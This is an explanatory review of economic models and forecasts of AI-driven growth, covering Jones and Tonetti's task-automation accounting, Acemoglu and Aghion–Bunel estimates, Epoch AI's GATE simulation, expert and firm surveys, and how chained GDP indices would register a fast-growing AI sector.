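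TFP growth therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machine advantage

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate both parts for American private business between 1950 and 2023 as follows.

1. The effectiveness of labour, which they derive from output per worker and the labour share, grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
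2. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The same workers could then concentrate on fewer tasks, and with σ at 0.3 this alone raises their effectiveness by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year.
3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent.
4. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. The machine advantage must therefore be about (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, which comes to 3.6 points before rounding.

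The second step assumes that the tasks firms automate have at least average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, more easily than tasks people find easy, such as walking. If firms instead automated tasks that used little labour, the baseline could be higher and the machine advantage smaller.

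They then imagine that machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the old ones. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost, leaving less than 0.2 per cent a year. The cost share of the machines' tasks would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual capital share of 42 per cent in 2023. After that, even very large improvements in the machines would have had little effect. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 57 per cent of later TFP growth in the car industry, 50 per cent in both retail and software, and 20 per cent in computer manufacturing.

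The calculation assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast if machines had fewer uses. It also depends on the definition of automation. If automation means only the moment when a task switches to machines, its contribution to growth is zero. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, where the answer depends on whether Google still counts as new twenty years after its founding.

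### Dating automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry it first listed 100 or more essential tasks that existed throughout the period and that people could do in principle. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Averaging over the tasks gives these figures for private business:

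| Year | Tasks done by machines |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". They chose it over hiring research assistants because it was faster and easier to keep consistent across industries. They plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. The instructions still look like a draft, since those for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that had automated a task.

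The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on these answers. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 per cent a year and accounts for nearly all TFP growth. The machine advantage then falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation explains almost none of that growth. The figure also depends on σ. Freezing automation removes 57 per cent of growth when σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent when σ is 0.5, in which case TFP would have fallen.

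Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The talk predates the March version, so the two figures come from different calculations. The evidence supports the claim that growth depended on machines taking over more tasks as well as improving, but it doesn't yet support a precise percentage.

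### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. Research consists of the same tasks as the rest of the economy, so the share of its tasks that is automated rises at the same pace. Jones and Tonetti set the returns to research, r, to one third, based on estimates by Bloom and his coauthors.

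The model has two scenarios, which differ in how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, machines everywhere keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had in private business. If AI breaks with the past, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, where the advantage is 9.5 points.

| | AI continues the past | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
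| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first simulation, growth speeds up so slowly that it would be hard to notice for decades. Machines already do 81 per cent of tasks, and if they take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, it takes about 40 years to halve the remainder. Growth still speeds up because each newly automated task leads to more output, more research and better machines.

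Jones and Tonetti model three cases for the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth data alone during that time which path the economy was on.

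For the middle case, Jones and Tonetti derive a measure of feedback, Φ (phi), that plays the same role as the threshold conditions above. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1:

Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × capital share / labour share)

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent. In the first simulation they are 0.5 and 4.13, and the capital share settles at 0.36, so Φ is 0.95, just below the value of 1 at which growth would explode. Long-run growth is Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, or 19 per cent a year if the population grows by 1 per cent a year. The economy would take far longer than a century to reach that rate.

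In the second simulation, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. A simple equation with that much feedback and initial growth of 4.2 per cent would reach infinity after about 23 years, but the full model takes about 40. The difference roughly measures how much weak links delay the explosion. The simulation starts in 2020, and American income per person has grown much more slowly than 4.2 per cent a year since then. If AI does break with past trends, the model's dates will need to be moved later.

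More recent versions show slightly faster growth. In the May talk, Jones showed growth rising from 2.0 per cent to 2.3, 2.6 and then 3.0 per cent if AI continues past trends, compared with 2.2, 2.5 and 2.9 per cent in the March paper. The corresponding figures for the fast case were 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 per cent.

### Research as a chain of tasks

Automating research could produce ideas that improve every task at once, but research has weak links too. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, applies this idea to laboratories in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). According to Jones and Tonetti, he suggests that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates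 research and development, and he measures them by each task's share of research costs.

If AI provides an unlimited supply of the tasks that make up half the cost of research, and σ is 0.5, the formula for unlimited software implies that research effort doubles, as it would with twice as many researchers. The table shows what happens as AI takes over more of the work, again with r at 0.32.

| Share of research costs with unlimited AI | Research effort | Technology, eventually |
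|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 2 | × 1.25 |
| 90% | × 10 | × 2.1 |
| 99% | × 100 | × 4.4 |

Raising the share of research tasks that are automated from 90 to 99 per cent improves technology by more than all the earlier automation combined. A laboratory that had automated its coding and data analysis might therefore see only a modest gain until AI could also choose the questions and judge the results. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues failed at these two tasks.

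The table treats all of the economy's research as one chain. Some fields could automate far more of their work than others, and a modest gain in one field could grow as better software leads to better chips and better chips lead to better software. Jones and Tonetti's simulation rules that out by assuming that every kind of research has the same mix of tasks as the whole economy. In their model, a shortage of electricians or nurses slows research on algorithms as much as it slows anything else.

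### The race between automation and weak links

Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation can still produce explosive growth, because weak links slow growth only while they remain. How fast automation must be depends on σ.

When AI labour becomes more abundant, it also becomes cheaper. If σ is below one, its share of total cost falls, and so does the strength of the feedback. Automating more tasks raises the share again. With σ at 0.5, and with AI and people each equally productive across the tasks they do,

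AI's cost / people's cost = (automated tasks / non-automated tasks)² / (AI labour per human worker)

If AI labour per worker rises a hundredfold, the right-hand side falls by a factor of 100 unless the ratio of automated to non-automated tasks rises tenfold. Starting from an even split, machines must go from doing 50 per cent of tasks to 91 per cent. For other elasticities, the ratio must be multiplied by the factor by which AI labour increases, raised to the power 1 − σ.

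| AI labour per worker | Tasks machines must do, σ = 0.5 | Tasks machines must do, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 50% | 50% |
| × 100 | 91% | 96% |
| × 10,000 | 99% | 99.8% |
| × 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

In the past, new automation roughly offset the falling cost of what machines already did, so the American capital share was 35 per cent in 1950 and 33 per cent in 2000. By 2023 it had risen to 42 per cent. But both changes were slow. Based on ChatGPT's dates, the ratio of automated to non-automated tasks rose nearly ninefold in 73 years. The world's stock of AI computing doubles every seven months, so it grows a hundredfold in just under four years. At that pace, with σ at 0.5, the ratio would have to rise tenfold every four years for AI's cost share to hold steady.

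Some kinds of work can be automated this quickly. Anthropic reported that the share of its research that Claude does under supervision rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, which raised the ratio of automated to non-automated work more than thirtyfold. But this kind of work was unusually suited to automation, and the share started near zero. Construction, nursing and teaching make up much more of the economy and have shown no comparable change.

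If some tasks always need people, that rules out a singularity more firmly than it rules out a period of very fast growth. Suppose 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated. Starting from an even split, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks can rise at most 32-fold, to 97 against 3. With σ at 0.5, that is enough to keep pace with a thousandfold rise in AI labour per worker. The explosion would eventually stall, but output could grow enormously first.

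### Disputes about the pace

The main published criticism of Jones and Tonetti is that they infer the future pace of automation from a period before general-purpose AI. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. A July 2026 post on the personal blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The fastest scenario in the version the post discusses, which uses a σ of 0.2, reaches 13 per cent.

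Jones and Tonetti disagree with Bayesian Investor mostly about robots. They think people will probably still do some tasks for at least several decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth, because systems that learn one task can now transfer much of that learning to others. On this view, robot software mainly requires more computing and data, and the hardware requires only ordinary engineering.

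The evidence for this is thin. The post relies on METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks, which mostly cover work on a computer, and assumes that the trend extends to physical tasks. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent, and Jones uses them as an example of a weak link that is slow to automate. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005, more than twenty years ago. Driving is also only one of thousands of physical tasks, though a robot that could learn any of them would not need twenty years for each.

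Bayesian Investor is right that the pace matters a great deal, even in Jones and Tonetti's own model. They give a rough formula for Φ in terms of the yearly automation rate x:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

Raising x from 1.7 to 4 per cent, the rate in computer manufacturing, increases Φ from about 1 to about 2 without any change in the elasticity σ. The blog also claims that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This is less convincing, because the blog predicts that energy will be the next bottleneck, and σ would then determine how much a shortage of energy limited everything else.

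### Does AI change the model itself?

A different objection is that AI may change relationships the model treats as fixed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses an earlier version of the paper, in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040. Coey considers the model a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different, because little in it is specific to AI.

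In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. Coey argues that real inventors would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks, since scarce tasks are the most expensive. The simulations leave out this incentive, which is a serious omission, but inventors had the same incentive in the past, and the accounting assumes that firms automated the costlier tasks first. The historical automation rate therefore already includes some of this effect. For progress to be faster, AI would have to make such research easier as well as more profitable.

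Coey also questions the exponents in the idea production function. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, or direct their efforts better, which would raise λ. Because Φ is 0.95 when AI continues the past, small changes are enough to cross the threshold. Keeping the other values the same gives these results:

| Returns to research r | Φ | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
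| 0.33 (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.95 | Growth rises towards 19% a year |
| 0.40 | 1.14 | Growth explodes |
| 0.50 | 1.43 | Growth explodes |

An r of 0.40 is within the range of existing estimates for human researchers, so the model's long-run prediction isn't robust even if AI changes nothing about research. Its prediction for the next few decades is more robust, because a Φ only slightly above 1 produces a very slow explosion.

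Coey suggests two further changes to the model that affect the pace. One is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, as a third input beside people and ordinary machines. Machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough to do, so this would matter mainly if digital workers multiplied faster than other machines or could do different tasks. The other is to let people and machines work together on the same task. In the present model, better machines don't help people with the tasks they still do themselves. If AI could make an electrician twice as fast at finding a fault, the weak link would become stronger without disappearing. Coey has not built either extension and acknowledges that it would take another model to displace the present one.

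### Which tasks growth depends on

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so a shortage of any one limits total output. Aghion and colleagues made a similar point in 2017 using the economist William Baumol's idea of the cost disease. When productivity rises in manufacturing but not in live music, musicians' wages still have to keep up with factory wages, so concerts take a growing share of spending. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

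A task can be hard to automate without being essential to growth. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) studies an economy where computing power can do all economically valuable work, though some tasks require a great deal of it. The paper separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. In the model, firms automate all the bottleneck work as computing becomes more abundant, and growth then depends on how fast computing expands. People may still do some of the supplementary work.

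Of Jones and Tonetti's examples, rewiring buildings is a plausible bottleneck, because a shortage of people who can do it could hold up new factories and data centres. Professional sport is not a plausible bottleneck, because the economy can still produce any amount of food, medicine and machinery even if fans always insist on human players. However, official GDP statistics may record less growth if spending shifts towards sport.

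Restrepo's conclusion depends on his assumption that computing can do all the bottleneck work. If there is even one bottleneck task that machines cannot do at any price, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. A law could create such a task, for example by reserving safety inspections of new power stations for licensed people.

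## Why economists' forecasts differ

Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over a decade. In a simulation by Epoch AI, the world economy is growing by 30 per cent a year by 2035. Both treat the economy as a set of tasks that machines can take over. Their forecasts differ because of a few assumptions, which readers can check separately.

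### Acemoglu's multiplication

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) relies on Hulten's theorem. For small changes, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises TFP by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. If a task accounts for $5 of every $100 of output and AI makes it 20 per cent cheaper, the economy saves $1 and TFP rises by 1 per cent.

The forecast needs four numbers:

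1. Tasks that AI could speed up substantially make up 19.9 per cent of GDP.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years.
3. Where they use it, AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs. This is the average of two experiments, one with analysts (40 per cent) and one with customer-service staff (14 per cent).
4. Labour accounts for 57 per cent of the cost of these tasks.

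Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

so TFP is about 0.7 per cent higher after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then argues that even this is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the context. Allowing for them brings the total below 0.53 per cent.

These figures are for total factor productivity (TFP). Better technology also leads firms to invest in more machines, so output per worker eventually rises by about one and a half times as much as TFP, or 0.1 percentage points a year. Some forecasts are for TFP and others are for output per worker, which makes them look further apart than they are.

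Acemoglu's formula covers the production of goods and services but leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismisses this effect in one sentence, and argues that making research more computing-intensive could by itself double productivity growth. Doubling is at the high end, since the earlier calculation using US returns to research gave an increase of about 50%.

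The omission could still matter more than everything the formula includes. Suppose AI raised research effort across the economy by 20 per cent at the start of the decade. If r is 0.32, λ is 1 and technology would otherwise grow at 1 per cent a year, TFP would be 1.7 per cent higher after ten years, more than twice Acemoglu's total.

### Ten times as much from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep the formula and change three of the four inputs.

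| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP growth added (points a year) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

Their best argument is that using the second input, 23 per cent, for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. The figure comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who asked where American firms would save money by using the technology at the prices of the time. If computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, as they recently have by one estimate, the share rises to about 50 per cent within ten years. If they halve every year, it reaches about 80 per cent.

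To estimate labour-cost savings, Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers' productivity rose by 56 per cent. For customer-service staff using an AI assistant, they use the gain of about 25 per cent reached after a few months instead of the 14 per cent gain in the first month.

Of the three changes, the higher exposure figure has the largest effect and the weakest support. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they contain, and Aghion and Bunel note that it doesn't measure shares of GDP. The experiments covered work in which AI was likely to help, so applying a 40 per cent saving to three times as many tasks assumes that AI helps as much with the others. Leaving exposure at 19.9 per cent and keeping the other two changes gives 0.23 percentage points a year.

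Taking the lowest and then the highest plausible value of every input, Aghion and Bunel get a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

Aghion and Bunel also make a forecast without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise growth as much as an earlier technology did. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom after 1995. Their estimate of 0.68 points of TFP growth corresponds to about 1 point of labour productivity growth, so the two methods give similar results. But the historical method assumes the size of the effect. In both cases, growth fell back once firms had adopted the technology. Aghion and Bunel expect the same of AI unless it also speeds up research, a possibility they too leave out of their estimate.

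### Later revisions

Both forecasts use evidence from 2023 and early 2024, before AI agents could work for hours on their own. Neither forecast has changed much since. Acemoglu's article appeared in a journal in 2025, and Aghion and Bunel repeated their original figures in a later article on interest.co.nz.

*Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD paper, includes two further effects. When one industry becomes more productive, its customers benefit from cheaper supplies, but Baumol's cost disease, described in the previous section, lowers average growth. The paper estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) raises the range slightly, to 0.3–0.7 points, with gains up to 50 per cent smaller in the other G7 countries.

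The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his estimate on investment in software, data and other intangible assets rather than on tasks. In a 2026 talk described by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he put AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth at up to 1 percentage point in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

Most estimates therefore now lie between Acemoglu's and about 1 point, but this is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen forecasts with their assumptions, and several of them depend on one another:

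- Economists writing for the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's framework.
- The Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of September 2025, which has AI raising GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, still uses the 23 per cent from computer vision.
- The Bank for International Settlements assumed a gain of 1.5 points a year, citing a forecast by Goldman Sachs and another by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

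Baily and his coauthors are unusual in including AI's effect on research. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 per cent of the economy, which raises output by 18 per cent over ten years. They then add 1 point a year for faster innovation, for a total of 2.8 points a year. They assume this extra point rather than deriving it from a production function for ideas.

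### An economy that invests in its own automation

Epoch AI's simulation, *GATE* (2025), whose lead author is Ege Erdil, works differently because output feeds back into AI. Each round has four steps:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how well the software uses it.
2. Effective compute spent on training determines which tasks AI can do. Effective compute spent on running AI determines how many digital workers are available for them.
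3. Digital workers, people and other capital produce output.
4. Part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

According to Cunningham, world output growth reaches 30 per cent a year by 2035 with the default settings, and may exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks.

The second result looks odd because automating a third of the economy brought modest gains in the previous section. But if everyone whose task AI takes over moves to the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, automating 30 per cent of tasks doubles output. Partial automation therefore produces very fast growth only if it happens very fast. Doubling output over four years means growth of almost 20 per cent a year, while doubling it over forty years means less than 2 per cent.

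In *GATE*, the speed comes from investment. An imaginary planner, rather than separate firms and investors, chooses investment for the whole economy to give people the most valuable consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. This planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a fifth of world output. By Epoch AI's own estimate, the five largest American investors in data centres spent about $450 billion on capital of all kinds that year, less than a fiftieth as much.

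Real investors don't know whether AI will automate most work, and they can't capture all the benefits if it does. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems, and uncertainty in particular would probably slow investment. The model also includes limits on energy and the costs of expanding too quickly. But actual investment is so far below the planner's that the date of 2035 has little value as a forecast. Erdil has said that he personally expects it to take more than ten years to reach growth of 30 per cent.

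Some of the model's simplifications lower its growth forecast rather than raise it. *GATE* leaves out all total factor productivity (TFP) growth that doesn't come from AI, so its digital workers never discover better drugs or better ways to build houses. Growth accelerates through reinvesting the output of machines in more machines, and research improves only chips and software.

Economists can also assume the date of automation instead of deriving it. Cunningham describes a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh in which growth rises to about 18 per cent a year if AI can do all work within twenty years. Someone who doubts that timeline can accept the rest of the model and still reject the forecast.

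### What economists expect

Most economists have never published a model of AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026 to find out what they expect. It put the same questions to 52 AI specialists (about half from AI companies and half from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

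Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

| Scenario | Examples |
|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day |
| Moderate | AI can do nearly all five-day software jobs; robotaxis can drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can cut years of research to months or days |

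The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents judged for themselves how widely firms would use it. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

The next table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth. The ranges in brackets are the medians of the respondents' own 10th and 90th percentiles.

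| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The overall forecasts are close to recent growth of 2.4 per cent, but they may still include a boost from AI. Official and private forecasters mostly predict slower growth, at about 2 per cent for the late 2020s, and the two that look as far ahead as the late 2040s predict 1.3 and 1.6 per cent.

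The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more surprising. Two decades after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth slightly below the 4.1 per cent average of 1951 to 1973. AI specialists expect faster growth, but nothing near tenfold growth. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040.

The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

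The economists' forecasts don't fit together perfectly. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects TFP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s and labour's share of income to fall to 45 per cent. In the simple model used earlier, output per worker eventually grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share, which here is 5.6 per cent a year, but the economists' median forecast for labour productivity growth is 4.0 per cent. The gap may arise partly because these are medians from separate questions and because capital takes time to catch up with technology, but economists may also be underestimating how much extra investment would follow from automation.

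Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Only about 3 per cent of the experts they invited completed the survey. The answers are also becoming outdated, because the share of Anthropic's research that Claude does under supervision has risen sharply since the survey closed. Another panel, questioned in February 2026, thought the rapid scenario more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts.

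### What firms have noticed so far

Forecasts for the next decade can't be checked yet, but some of them imply effects that should already be visible. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

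Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

This result fits Acemoglu's forecast but is weak evidence for it, because a gain of 0.1 points a year adds up to 0.3 per cent over three years, too little for an executive to notice. The result is harder to reconcile with the higher of Aghion and Bunel's historical comparisons, the one with electricity, in which labour productivity growth rises by 1.3 points from 2024 onwards. The average firm would then have gained about 2.6 per cent by the end of 2025. If nine firms in ten gained nothing, the tenth would need to have gained about 26 per cent. The electricity comparison could still be right about the size of the effect if the gains start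 later than 2024.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year, a rate between the two forecasts. They also expect it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while employees expect an increase of 0.5 per cent.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, find similar results among American companies. They surveyed 734 senior financial executives, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while small ones expected modest growth in theirs. There was little sign that overall employment would fall soon, though clerical work was declining and demand for technical skills was rising.

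### Capabilities, adoption and response

Forecasters can disagree about what AI will be able to do, how fast firms will adopt it, and how adoption will affect the economy. Cunningham thinks AI's capabilities are the main source of disagreement: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

| Forecast | What AI can do | Adoption | Economy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Help with 20% of tasks | 23% of those in ten years | One-off cost saving |
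| Aghion and Bunel | Help with 60% of tasks | 50% of those in ten years | One-off cost saving |
| *GATE* | More tasks as computing grows, eventually all | Follows investment | Output pays for more AI |
| Economists, rapid scenario | Surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | Slow | Growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s |

Cunningham is largely right about the first two rows. About two thirds of the proportional gap between them comes from what AI can do (which tasks it helps with and how much it saves on each), and the other third comes from adoption.

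Better AI and faster adoption cannot bring their formula's forecast up to *GATE*'s. Even if AI helped with every task, firms used it everywhere and it always saved 40 per cent of labour costs, the formula would give only 2.3 points of TFP growth a year. Hulten's theorem is also unreliable for changes that large. Growth of 30 per cent requires feedback, in which AI's output pays for more AI or its discoveries lead to more discoveries.

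The survey by Karger and colleagues also counts against Cunningham. In it, about 84 per cent of the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for the late 2020s came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 per cent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about which scenario would occur.

The last figure is somewhat too low because the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagree widely about which of those two is more likely, but their growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points, so separating them would add roughly 2 per cent. A larger problem is that the "rapid" scenario has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely surpasses people, and another may imagine AI that is still improving quickly in 2040. Karger and colleagues would count the resulting difference in forecasts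 as a disagreement about economics.

Experts who assume similar AI capabilities can make very different forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu think a tenfold increase in the growth rate this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most human work, while the median economist in the survey expects 3.5 per cent growth two decades after AI reaches roughly that level.

The survey can't fully separate how quickly economists expect AI to be adopted from how much they expect growth to respond, because its scenarios specify only what AI can do. Slow adoption would delay fast growth, while a few tasks that always need people could prevent it. The economists' other answers suggest that they expect both obstacles. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that AI will assist with 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050, but they expect growth to rise by only 0.2 percentage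 points over the same period.

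## Whether GDP would show the acceleration

Most of the forecasts above are of GDP, so they depend on how statisticians combine millions of products into one number. Enormous growth in one product can leave that number almost unchanged. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American AI production, adjusted for quality, rose by more than 2,000 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. GDP growth stayed moderate in those years.

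### Adding up computers and oranges

Statisticians measure real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each product, weighted by its share of spending. If computers account for 20 per cent of spending, 1 per cent more computers adds 0.2 per cent to real GDP.

Because spending shares change over time, the weights used to calculate GDP growth must change too. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) gives the example of an economy that makes only computers and oranges and spends half its income on each. The number of computers grows by 10 per cent a year and the number of oranges stays the same. With weights that follow spending, growth is 5 per cent every year. Under the older American method, which valued everything at the prices of one base year, growth would start at 5 per cent and reach 7.2 per cent after ten years, because computers would still be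 valued at their base-year price after they had become cheaper.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, now uses a Fisher index. It calculates the growth ratio between two years twice, once at the first year's prices and once at the second year's. It then multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, as Boston University's *Chapter 8 Appendix* (2020) explains. Linking these yearly results gives chained GDP.

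### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose one sector, say AI services, accounts for 2 per cent of spending and doubles its output every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. With the weights from the start of the year, GDP growth in the first year is

0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 2 = 4 per cent

How spending on AI services changes as they become more abundant depends on the elasticity of substitution between them and other products. If it is 0.5, doubling the relative quantity of AI services cuts their relative price to a quarter, so spending on them halves relative to spending on other products.

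| Year | Share of spending at the start | GDP growth, start-of-year weights | GDP growth, Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.03% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.53% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.14% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

After five years the sector produces 32 times as much as at the start, but its share has fallen to 0.07 per cent and GDP growth is back to about 2 per cent. The Fisher figures are lower in the early years because they also use end-of-year prices, and AI services are much cheaper by the end of each year.

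A higher elasticity gives a very different path:

| Elasticity | Share of spending after 5 years | After 10 years | GDP growth in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.002% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 35% |

Chained GDP can show explosive growth. If AI services can replace most of what people buy, spending shifts towards them and annual growth passes 30 per cent within eleven years.

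### A mistake or a true report?

The low growth in the first table is arguably correct, because prices reflect what buyers would pay for one more unit, and a further doubling of something already abundant is worth little to them. Over the first five years, the sector's rapid growth makes the economy about 2 per cent better off than if the sector had grown at the same rate as everything else. That is also the most the weak-link formula allows for a sector of this size.

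*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which this defence works. Everyone must have the same tastes, and those tastes must be homothetic, meaning that someone with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. One can then measure wellbeing by a function U that doubles when every quantity doubles. Shoppers buy each product until its price is proportional to the extra U from one more unit. A product's share of spending, as a fraction, therefore equals the percentage by which U rises when people have 1 per cent more of it. The average of the products' growth rates, weighted by continuously updated spending shares, is then exactly the growth rate of U.

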